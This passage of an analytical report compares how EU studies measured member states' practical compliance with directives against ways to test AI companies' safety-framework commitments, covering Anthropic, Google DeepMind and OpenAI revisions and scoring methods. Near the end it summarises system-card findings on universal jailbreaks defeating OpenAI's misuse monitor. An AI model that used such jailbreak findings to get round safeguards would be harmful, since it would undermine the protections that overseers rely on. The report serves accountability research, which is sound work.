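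Stelling and colleagues warn that the documents may not reflect practice. A company scores too low if its staff are careful but its framework is thin, and too high if nobody follows its detailed framework. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because they face less pressure to carry out what they publish. The scores also measure whether a process is present, not how good it is, so a company can get credit for defining a threshold that it has set far too high.

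### Which clauses a company could ever break

A clause can be tested in practice only if some event would break it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of its voluntary framework, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers from its models, "every 3-6 months". If seven months pass without a report, anyone can tell that Anthropic has broken this commitment.

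Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that safety cases, the structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable, "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". If users found an easy way around a safeguard and Google left its safety case unchanged, it would not have broken this clause, because "may" allows it to do nothing. Replacing "may" with "will" would barely help, since Google would still decide what was necessary.

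In version 2.0, Google had promised to update the safety case by red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and revising its threat models. The promise had no deadline, but Google would have broken it by revising a threat model and never updating the safety case.

Some clauses are precise, but only insiders can check them. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, according to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but outsiders can't count the recipients. An examiner should record separately whether an event could breach a clause and whether outsiders would see the breach.

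Precise clauses aren't always the important ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, concedes that nothing in it forces the company to write good Risk Reports. An index that rewarded only clauses specific enough to be broken would encourage companies to promise trivial things with exact dates.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

An AI company can change both its practice and the commitments that outsiders measure it against. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. An EU member state, by contrast, can't change the directive that its law is measured against, because only the EU's legislators can do that. If the state raises its limit on weekly working hours to 60, the directive still requires 48, and the Commission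 can open a case against the new law.

Anthropic also keeps its compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so it has more than one text to revise. When it announced the compliance framework in December 2025, Anthropic described the voluntary policy as its view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

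Anthropic's legal compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the thresholds in its voluntary policy. As Anthropic described it in July 2026, the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. But the voluntary policy also contains its own plans and reporting duties, so an examiner has to read both documents.

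The division also affects which promises a company can withdraw without legal trouble. In its December announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning the transparency practices the law made compulsory. Anthropic's best-known promise, to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, was in its voluntary policy, and the company openly dropped that promise two months after the announcement.

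### What version 3.0 changed

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". But a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

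Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its current "ASL-3" protections, which include filters against weapons-related requests, access controls and security for model weights. It moved stronger security, roughly enough to resist theft by a state, into its recommendations for the industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

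Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

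In return, Anthropic added requirements to publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports must cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The roadmap sets out goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but calls "not hard commitments". An outside party must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version.

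The change raises the question of whether Anthropic still conforms to the Seoul pledge to hold back any model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. Version 3.0 does not promise this unconditionally. Anthropic lists both its frameworks under the pledge, so an examiner would also have to check the compliance framework. If neither contains the promise, Anthropic's text does not conform to the pledge, regardless of its reasons for the change.

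### The argument over the change

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the revision in a personal capacity. He doesn't think it would help for one company to pause while others continue, because the evidence would probably be too unclear to persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, and after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing in this "grey zone" would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

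He also considered the next level of safeguards out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect those models from state-backed attackers by then, short of a pause that might last years or security measures with a similar effect. Because so much depended on the result, staff were under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold. He thinks targets work better when a company can reach them, and he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons.

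Critics replied to him on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others argued that the pause had been the main safety reason for having such a policy, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Some pointed to the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make. Another objection was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

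*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. But he replied that he had always expected large changes, that his earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

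The critics' point about revision holds whatever Anthropic's motives were. If a company can withdraw a promise just before it becomes hard to keep, the promise is weak evidence of what the company will do then. Karnofsky's point about pressure is also serious for anyone who measures compliance, because a strict clause can bias the test that triggers it. If staff know that a positive result will stop the company's work, a negative result is less believable.

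Williams and Freund, who write for the research centre GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more positively. They preferred an honest policy to a promise they already doubted Anthropic would keep. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses most of the redactions.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's new policy more easily in ordinary times because it replaces a promise they could have tested only in a crisis with several they can test every few months. But the new promises are much weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave in a crisis.

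### Revisions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 22 September 2025, made several clauses less exact. For example, version 2.0 had a threshold for models that speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 compared the speed-up only with "historical rates". An observer could have used data to argue that a model had doubled the 2020–2024 rate, but "historical" could refer to almost any period.

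Google also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and, for the first time, allowed itself to weigh a model's added risk against what competitors had already released. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The new version was stronger in one respect: it added harmful manipulation to the risks Google tracks.

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list of categories was almost certainly incomplete. OpenAI had dropped that commitment by version 2, dated 15 April 2025. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored above 10% on looking for unknown risks. OpenAI still had the highest overall score for identifying risks, partly because it divided the dangers of autonomous models into detailed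 subcategories, so a comparison of total scores could easily have hidden the dropped commitment.

A weaker text doesn't always mean weaker practice. A company may simplify its public document while improving its internal procedures, or it may discover that the original promise was a bad one. If it doesn't publish its reasons, outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a decline in its safety practice.

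### A change log for promises

Outsiders could keep a public log with one line for each clause that a company changes. Each line would give the old and new wording, the date, the company's reason, whether the change weakened or strengthened the promise, and how near the company's models were to the relevant threshold. Some entries, without the full wording and reasons, might look like this:

| Date | Clause | Change | Direction | How near a model was |
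|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, unknown risks | Dropped the dedicated workstream | Weaker | No threshold involved |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, theft by insiders | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | Weaker | ASL-3 took effect the same month |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI, cyber thresholds | Removed the draft's figures | Weaker | Grok 4 had already exceeded them |
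| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, cyber thresholds | Merged two thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one definition | Less precise | Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert level |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, pausing | Made delay depend on competitors | Weaker | Next thresholds possible within two years |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, Risk Reports | Added regular reports | Stronger | No threshold involved |
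| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, automated research | Excluded cases where overall AI progress is not speeding up | Narrower | Not stated in Anthropic's log |

Anthropic already keeps a change log with dates and, for most versions, reasons. In the April 2026 entry, Anthropic described its edits to the threshold for automated research as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that some were substantive, which shows why someone outside the company should judge the direction of each change.

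In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. Under the new version, the threshold is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. That aim is reasonable, but the revision means fewer situations would trigger the threshold.

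The last column matters most for judging motives. Several of these changes came when a model was at or near the threshold in question. That timing fits companies moving the threshold to avoid crossing it, but it also fits honest corrections, because companies learn most about a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic said it excluded insiders because its models were more likely to be misused by users who tricked them than by employees who stole them. Karnofsky later wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be true, but the second should worry an observer.

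These entries are examples, so they can't show how often companies weaken their promises. A complete log could, if two people classified each change independently and published their disagreements. The log would also help observers judge individual releases. An observer should record which version of the framework was in force when the company began its final tests of a model, and judge the release by that version. If the company changed the text before the release, the observer can report a second result under the new wording.

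## How EU studies test whether a law is applied in practice

Comparing a national law with the Working Time Directive doesn't show whether hospitals keep to the 48-hour limit. Information about practice is hard to get, so most researchers have studied transposition, the writing of directives into national law. *Even Rules, Uneven Practices* (Versluis 2007) cites a review of 39 studies of how states implement EU law, 69% of which dealt mainly with transposition.

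The studies that did examine practice used interviews, inspectors' records or reports that consultants wrote for the European Commission. Interviews can explain why a law fails but seldom yield a compliance rate. Inspectors' records do, though usually for one narrow rule. Consultants' reports cover many laws and nearly every state, but their results depend on what the consultants considered good enough.

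### Ninety cases of labour law

The largest interview study, *Complying with Europe* (Falkner, Treib and colleagues, 2005), followed six labour directives through the 15 states that belonged to the EU before 2004, 90 cases in all. The directives covered working time, parental leave, written information about employment conditions, and the protection of pregnant, young and part-time workers. *Comparing Europeanisation Effects* (Falkner, 2003) reports about 180 interviews with experts from public administrations, interest groups and labour inspectorates. The team checked what ministry officials had told them by interviewing trade unions, employers' organisations and campaign groups.

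The results for transposition were poor. States transposed fewer than a third of the cases almost on time and essentially correctly.

The team judged application by examining each state's enforcement system. They asked whether the authorities could coordinate and steer enforcement, whether they could put enough pressure on employers who broke the rules, and whether they gave employers and workers enough information. France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain had significant problems with at least one of these. This tests whether good application is possible, so a state could pass and still have many employers who ignored the law.

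Two popular theories did little to explain the 90 cases. One is that states resist directives that differ greatly from their existing law, and the other is that transposition gets harder as more political actors can block it. The team instead grouped the states by how they typically handled directives, first into three "worlds of compliance" and later into four.

| World | Transposition | Application | States |
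|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Usually on time and correct | Usually good | Denmark, Finland, Sweden |
| Domestic politics | Depends on whether parties and interest groups want the change | Usually good | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, UK |
| Transposition neglect | Often nothing happens until the Commission intervenes | Mixed | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal |
| Dead letters | Depends on domestic politics | Usually poor | Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia |

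The groups are ideal types, and not every state fits its group well. Spain, for example, is in the group of states that usually apply their laws well, although the team found significant problems in its enforcement system.

### Dead letters in the new member states

The fourth group came from a second project, on the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, which all joined the EU in 2004. Falkner and a partly new team studied three directives, on working time, equal treatment of women and men, and discrimination at work. *Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States* (Falkner 2010) reports that the four states completed ten of the 12 transpositions largely on time and essentially correctly, far better than the older members had done with similar directives.

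However, the new laws had little effect in practice. Neither governments nor campaign groups had publicised them well, so many employees didn't know their rights, especially the right to equal treatment. Others feared losing their jobs if they complained, even though the equality directives forbid employers to retaliate. After decades of socialism, people still found the idea of suing an employer alien. The courts had too many cases, and labour inspectors concentrated on illegal work and on health and safety. Trade unions and women's groups were mostly too weak to make up for this.

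The researchers called such laws dead letters. They also moved Ireland and Italy into the new group, because both had political fights over transposition and poor enforcement. Ireland's central labour inspectorate, for instance, had very few resources at the time of the research.

Nobody could have found these problems by reading the statutes, but Falkner gives no figure for how many employers broke which rule. The evidence also covers only 12 cases in one policy area and comes largely from people whose job was to know about problems. It supports the conclusion that workers in these states often could not use their new rights, but it can't show how much worse application was than in Germany.

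### The dispute over the typology

*In search of the worlds of compliance* (Toshkov, 2007) tested the original three groups with survey answers and official statistics. If a culture of obeying the law sets the Nordic states apart, their citizens should value obedience more than other Europeans. The survey showed higher general trust in the Nordic states but no clear difference in attitudes to following rules. In transposition figures for 1998 to 2005, the groups ranked in the expected order, but the differences were only marginally significant. Toshkov also found no sign that party politics mattered more in the "domestic politics" group than elsewhere.

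Falkner, Hartlapp and colleagues (2007) defended their typology in *In Search of the Worlds of Compliance*, arguing that the groups describe how states typically go about transposition, not how well they end up doing it. Some of the best performers in their sample were outside the Nordic group. This defence makes the typology harder to test, and Toshkov had already objected to an explanation that leads to no observable pattern of results. The team did say that new case studies would count against the typology if they showed states handling directives differently from the way their group predicts.

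Their second argument was that the official statistics are unreliable. For their own 90 cases, they compared the date on which a state notified the Commission with the date on which they judged its law essentially correct. The average delay was 18.5 months by notification date and 34.8 months by their own date. In individual cases the two dates differed by more than 28 months on average, more than the gap between the two averages, because the errors ran in both directions. Many states notified long before their law was essentially correct, while Denmark and the Netherlands sometimes notified only after they had complied. Across the six directives, the discrepancies totalled more than 200 months each for Germany and Belgium.

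That argument doesn't work against Thomson (2009), who used the team's own data. According to the typology, a factor such as how well a directive fits existing national arrangements should have different effects in different worlds. Thomson found effects in the same direction in every world. This objection is the more damaging one because the team partly derived the typology from these data, so it should have fit them best.

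The typology is therefore a doubtful guide to how quickly a state will transpose a directive. But Toshkov and Thomson tested transposition and did not examine whether employers or inspectors followed the law afterwards. The finding about dead letters doesn't depend on the typology and needs a different kind of test.

### Checking the sheets in the factory

Versluis chose a directive for which inspectors could check compliance by looking at a document. The Safety Data Sheets Directive of 1991 requires anyone who puts a dangerous chemical on the market to give professional customers a sheet on how to handle it, much as an AI company publishes a system card with a model. A sheet usually has four to six pages and always has 16 headings, such as ingredients, first aid and storage. The sheet for chlorine dioxide should include an instruction for workers to wear a gas mask, goggles and gloves when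 they deal with a major spill.

Versluis compared the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and Spain. They had less than three months to transpose the directive, and all four took about two years longer. Their laws followed its wording almost literally. Versluis judged all four correct and complete, so a conformity check would have found nothing wrong.

To learn what happened next, Versluis interviewed 46 people, including 19 inspectors and representatives of 14 chemical companies. Another 31 inspectors and 56 companies filled in questionnaires. She also collected the results of inspection projects, in which officials had visited companies and asked for the sheets.

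| Inspection project | What inspectors checked | Sheet present | Content acceptable, if present | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe-wide, 1996–97 | 1,905 substances in 100 companies | 66% | 80% | 53% |
| Netherlands, first project | 336 substances and preparations | 335 of 336 | 14% | 14% |
| Netherlands, trading companies | 120 sheets | 119 of 120 | 29% | 29% |
| Baden-Württemberg, Germany, 2000 | 237 companies | In 58% of companies | Not reported | Not reported |

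The last column is the product of the two before it. In the Europe-wide project, for example, 66% of the substances had a sheet and 80% of those sheets were correct, so the last column shows 0.66 × 0.80, or 53%. Nearly half the substances had no sheet or a wrong one. At least four states had by then written the rule correctly into law.

In the first two Dutch projects, measured compliance depended heavily on what inspectors checked. Checking only whether the sheets existed would have shown nearly perfect compliance in both. When the inspectors read the 16 headings, they rated only 14% of the sheets in the first project as sufficient. In a third Dutch project, inspectors found infringements at 13 of 16 companies.

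The share of sheets with acceptable content also varied widely, from 80% in the Europe-wide project to 14% in the first Dutch one. Dutch inspectors used a standard method with a computerised checklist, so they probably found mistakes that a quicker look would have missed. Dutch companies are unlikely to have written sheets that much worse than everyone else's. A country can appear to have the worst compliance because it inspects more thoroughly than others.

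Versluis doesn't explain how the inspectors chose the companies, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. She had no inspection results for Spain. A representative of the chemical industry there told her that many companies received sheets in English and ran them through automatic translators, which produced incomprehensible sentences. Even a perfect sheet doesn't show whether anyone wore the gas mask.

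### Why inspectors left the sheets alone

None of the four countries inspected the sheets rigorously. Britain had more than 700 inspectors who could have done so, but each had to enforce all health and safety law at a set of companies and could largely decide what to check. One told Versluis that the sheets were "not on top of everyone's list of things to do". German inspectors had similar freedom, and each of the three German states in the study ran a single project on the sheets and then left checks to individual inspectors. In Spain, inspectors in Madrid checked for the sheets, but those in Catalonia and Valencia mostly did not.

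Versluis concluded that the directive was poorly applied mainly because of low salience, meaning that few people noticed the subject or thought it important. The usual explanations didn't seem to fit, since the directive was clear, it suited existing institutions, and no government was trying to resist it. The sheets had never attracted media attention, and nobody had connected them with an accident. When Britain introduced new rules on major industrial accidents, an inspector who had been pressing for more attention to the sheets saw minor topics pushed aside.

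She argued that neglect is normal with a subject like this, and that the puzzle is why anyone enforces the rule at all. The Netherlands enforced it with only ten inspectors, who spent a small part of their time on it. One project leader could put the sheets on the agenda for the whole country, and inspectors then had to use the standard method and its list of penalties. The Dutch had also covered the sheets in a separate law, while the other three countries had put them into broader legislation on chemicals, where they were easier to overlook.

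This explanation is plausible, but a study of one directive in four states can't establish it. The Netherlands differed from the others in several ways, so we can't tell whether the central planning, the compulsory method or the separate law made the difference. Versluis also rules out a lack of resources as an explanation, yet she says that enforcement agencies have more rules than their inspectors could check. Salience may determine which rules the agencies drop, but they have to drop some because they are short of time.

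It is also unclear how much the Dutch inspections improved compliance. Dutch companies had nearly all their sheets, compared with two-thirds in the Europe-wide project. But nearly all the sheets were already there in the first Dutch project, so the Dutch projects can't explain the difference.

### Scoring a directive provision by provision

Inspection records like these exist for few directives. Many more are covered by evaluations that the Commission regularly pays outside experts, mostly consultancies, to write on how member states have carried out a directive. Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016) turned these experts' written judgements into numbers in *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*.

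The study used only reports that assessed the main provisions of a directive separately, gave reasons for any criticism and covered all or most member states. The reports had to date from 2007 to 2013 and be published at least several years after the transposition deadline. This left 65 directives with information on legal conformity in 27 states, but only 24 directives with information on application.

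For example, the experts reported that Bulgaria and Lithuania had not transposed one clause of a directive on refugees. They found a legal problem with the clause in the Czech Republic, France, Romania and Spain, and a practical problem in Luxembourg and Slovakia. A simple count of states with "problems" would have put all eight in one group.

At least three people coded each report on application independently and then discussed their disagreements. If they couldn't agree on a case, they left it out. The score for one directive in one state is:

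**application rate = provisions correctly applied ÷ relevant provisions assessed × 100**

Suppose a report assesses 12 provisions of a directive, two of which don't concern a particular state. If that state applies eight of the other ten correctly, its application rate is 80%. The researchers calculated legal conformity the same way, so they could compare a state's law with its practice.

The formula gives every provision equal weight. A state that granted paid leave and rest breaks but ignored the 48-hour limit would still get a high score for the Working Time Directive. The formula also scores each provision as either right or wrong, so a rule that employers break once a year counts the same as one they break every day. Versluis's figures are much better on this point because they give the share of sheets that passed.

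### Fast on paper, average in practice

Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama used these scores to compare ten Central and Eastern European states that joined in 2004 and 2007 with the 15 older members. The newer members were generally quicker to transpose, and the Commission sent them fewer formal warnings for being late. Zhelyazkova and colleagues suggest that the newer members had learned to adopt large amounts of EU law quickly while preparing to join.

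The newer members transposed directives faster, but they were no better than the older members at writing the law correctly or applying it. Their average scores were slightly lower, though not significantly so. Punctuality would therefore have been a poor predictor of which states applied the law better. However, the comparison is between groups of states, so it doesn't show that transposing a particular directive quickly makes people apply it worse.

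The newer members applied directives significantly worse than the older ones only in social policy, the area Falkner's team had studied. So the study supports the team's finding of dead letters in that area but gives no reason to extend it to other kinds of law. Börzel and Sedelmeier (2016) likewise concluded in *Larger and More Law Abiding?* that enlargement had not worsened compliance with EU law.

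Even in social policy, the difference may have little to do with east and west. It disappeared when Zhelyazkova and colleagues took account of how effective each state's administration was, as measured by a widely used international index. The older members scored so much higher on this index that the two explanations are hard to separate, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 12 states of similar capacity, eight newer members and four older ones (Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain). In this comparison, which used only 41 observations, better administration still went with better application, and being an older member made no significant difference.

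The lack of a gap in other areas is also somewhat uncertain. Of the 24 directives with application data, 14 concern justice and home affairs, such as asylum and migration. Only three concern the internal market and three the environment. With so few directives, a moderate difference between east and west could easily go unnoticed.

### Weak points in the evidence

The most obvious problem is the shortage of reports. Researchers had information on application for barely a third as many directives as they had for legal conformity. *Problems of Operationalisation and Data in EU Compliance Research* (Hartlapp and Falkner 2008), written by two members of Falkner's original team, had earlier described the whole field's findings as ambivalent and called for more awareness of its limits.

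The directives are not a random sample either, because Zhelyazkova and colleagues could use only those with suitable reports. They checked that states' notification records for these directives resembled those for EU law in general. This suggests that the sample is typical in transposition, but they also found that notification is a poor guide to application. If the Commission tends to order reports on directives that are causing trouble, the average application rate in the sample will be lower than the rate for EU law in general.

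The results also depend on the consultants' judgement. Three coders can check that they have read a report correctly, but they can't correct the consultant's mistakes. One consultancy, Milieu, assessed the legal conformity of all 22 environmental directives, so states probably faced the same standard in that area. This makes it easier to compare states on the environment, but harder to compare the environment with other areas. Some judgements are also debatable. An assessor marked Austria's law on bathing water as incorrect on one point because it left out a deadline in 2008. Austria had passed the law in 2009, when that deadline was already over, so the assessor counted a delay in transposition as an error in the text.

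Later studies have dealt with some of these difficulties. *When Practice Goes beyond Legislators' Expectations* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2018), by the same researchers, looked for cases in which practice was better than the law. It found that officials and others often did more than an incomplete or ambiguous national law required, particularly if the public supported the policy. An observer who assumes that practice can only fall short of the text will miss these cases.

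Zhelyazkova and Thomann, in *‘I did it my way’*, studied 277 combinations of directive and state to see how the changes states make to a directive affect its application. States that added more rules than the directive required were more likely to have several serious problems in practice, while states that made the requirements stricter were less likely to. Poland and Spain, for example, each added three kinds of fine for companies that transport illegal immigrants, which left officials unsure when to use which. France made a general duty more definite by telling employers and employees to negotiate about the pay gap between women and men. Strict requirements may therefore be evidence of good practice, but the length of a text is not.

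Zhelyazkova and Thomann also allowed for the length of each report. Longer reports were more likely to record several serious problems, so some of what looks like poor application may only reflect how much the consultant wrote.

But they too relied on evaluations from 2007 to 2013, so their evidence is no more recent. Versluis's inspection figures are older still, and Falkner's team studied labour directives from the 1990s. An inspectorate that was understaffed then may now have enough staff, or even fewer than before.

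## Testing AI companies commitment by commitment from public evidence

The provision-by-provision scoring of EU directives relied on consultants' existing reports of how member states applied the law. No equivalent reports exist for AI companies. An observer has the companies' frameworks, system cards, posts and replies to journalists, and whatever outside testers publish. The same kind of scoring works with this material, but many provisions will be impossible to score, and the results need to show how many.

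### From a framework to a score

The first step is to split a company's safety framework into single commitments. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a short paragraph on public disclosure contains at least four. It commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each category of risk it tracks, its reasons for deploying the model and, if the model is above the High threshold, information about the safeguards. Each commitment needs to be checked separately, since OpenAI could keep three and break the fourth.

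The coder then names the event that triggers each commitment and writes down, before looking at any release, what would show that the company kept or broke it. The order matters because someone who has already read the system card will be tempted to choose a test that gives the expected answer. Four lines from OpenAI's framework might look like this:

| Commitment | Trigger | Would show it kept | Would show it broken |
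|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results for each tracked category | A major deployment | Results for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | A system card that leaves one out |
| Have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | A model with High cybersecurity capability | Published evidence that the safeguards meet OpenAI's High standard | OpenAI's admission that they don't |
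| Give employees who ask a summary of the test results | An employee's request | Accounts from employees who received one | Accounts from employees whom OpenAI refused without good reason |
| Publicly acknowledge lowering safeguards because of a rival's release | OpenAI lowers its safeguards | A public statement | A leak about an unannounced change |

Each line gets one of three codes: shown kept, shown broken or not observable. If the trigger never occurred, the line isn't counted, just as the EU researchers left out provisions that didn't concern a particular state. In the last row, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has never lowered its safeguards for this reason, and so has nothing to acknowledge, or has lowered them quietly and broken its promise. The code therefore has to be "not observable".

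The coder also has to decide what counts as evidence. A company's unsupported claim that it did something shouldn't be enough to code a commitment as "shown kept", because companies would then be grading themselves. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about outside testing. OpenAI named nine evaluators for GPT-5, and one of them, METR, published its own full report. xAI said in a survey that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, but it named no evaluator. The Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

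On a promise to have outsiders test a model, OpenAI would get the code "shown kept" and the other four companies would get "not observable". Accepting the survey answers would even put xAI ahead of OpenAI on timing, because xAI reported that its outside tests finished before its staff began using the model widely, whereas OpenAI's finished afterwards.

Two people should code every line independently and publish how often their initial codes matched. It helps to choose people with different starting positions, such as a critic of the company and someone who has worked in the industry. If they still disagree after discussing their differences, they should publish both codes.

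The result is a range:

**lowest possible compliance = shown kept ÷ all triggered commitments × 100**

**highest possible compliance = (shown kept + not observable) ÷ all triggered commitments × 100**

Suppose a company has ten triggered commitments, and the coders find four kept, one broken and five not observable. Its compliance rate is then between 40%, if it broke all five unobservable commitments, and 90%, if it kept them all.

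Leaving out the five unknowns and reporting four out of five, or 80%, would be right only if the company keeps its commitments equally often where outsiders can't look. This is a risky assumption because companies choose much of what outsiders see. The width of the range also shows the share of commitments that outsiders can't check.

If a second company kept six commitments and broke two, and two more can't be observed, its range is 60% to 80%. That range lies inside the first company's, so we can't tell from the evidence which company complies better. Ranking them by proven breaches would put the first company ahead, but possibly only because it publishes less.

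### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive test of this kind. It covers eight commitments that companies made from July 2023 onward. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

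The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), although it had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn the point, not that they found a breach. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and they have a decent reason to keep some details from thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without disclosing any evidence. If the study had a third code for "not observable", most of the zeros would move to it. Compliance on weight security could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, the study's score, to near 100%.

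Some points were awarded generously, so even the lower limit may be slightly too high. Fourteen companies scored 100% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce them. The other eight got full marks because they had nothing to mark. If all 32 of those points came from commitments that never applied, leaving them out would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%. Meta also earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

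The researchers published every score, which lets readers find mistakes. The 17% average for weight security includes a zero for Palantir, but the detailed table gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23%. The overall average rounds to 53% either way. The weight security commitment is also an odd fit for Palantir, and Wang and colleagues argue that the White House should have matched commitments to each company's business.

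Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. That sounds high, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would also agree about half the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

If both researchers awarded points on about 53% of the items, the rate in the final scores, they would agree by chance on 0.53² + 0.47², or 50%, of them. They agreed on 75.6%, so kappa is (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51. By this rough calculation, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial.

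The researchers trace many of the disagreements to the commitments' ambiguous wording. It is unclear, for example, what a company would have to do to "advance privacy". They also sharpened their criteria as disagreements came up. This probably made the final scores more consistent, but it means they set some of the criteria after seeing the evidence.

### What a system card can settle

The White House commitment on public reporting is an exception because companies promised to publish. If a thorough search finds no report, the company has probably broken the commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations.

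Dutch inspectors found the same pattern in safety data sheets for chemicals. Nearly every sheet was present, but in one project only 14% were good enough. Counting system cards is likewise easy but shows little about their content.

The disclosure promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can serve as a checklist. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, described the tests on OpenAI's latest coding model, gave results for all three tracked categories, set out the safeguards against misuse and explained why OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable. All four disclosure commitments are therefore rated "shown kept".

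The more important promise is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the card contains a lot of evidence on this. OpenAI's automated monitor, built to block dangerous requests for help with hacking, caught 78% of the risky user prompts and 89% of the risky responses in a deliberately difficult test set. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that work across a whole set of forbidden requests, and found six. The UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, that jailbreak worked on 78% of the forbidden requests in a set that OpenAI supplied.

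OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently small. It argued that jailbreaks are hard to find and that further monitoring would catch people who used them. Security experts would disagree about that argument, and OpenAI never set a figure that would have counted as failure, so this promise is coded "not observable" even though the card is detailed. A card with the same headings but no figures would also have passed the presence check, while giving critics much less evidence to examine.

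### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The Midas Project made all four accusations examined here. It is a campaign group that looks for broken promises, so its cases can't show how often companies break them. Its interpretations of the promises also need checking against the companies' own texts.

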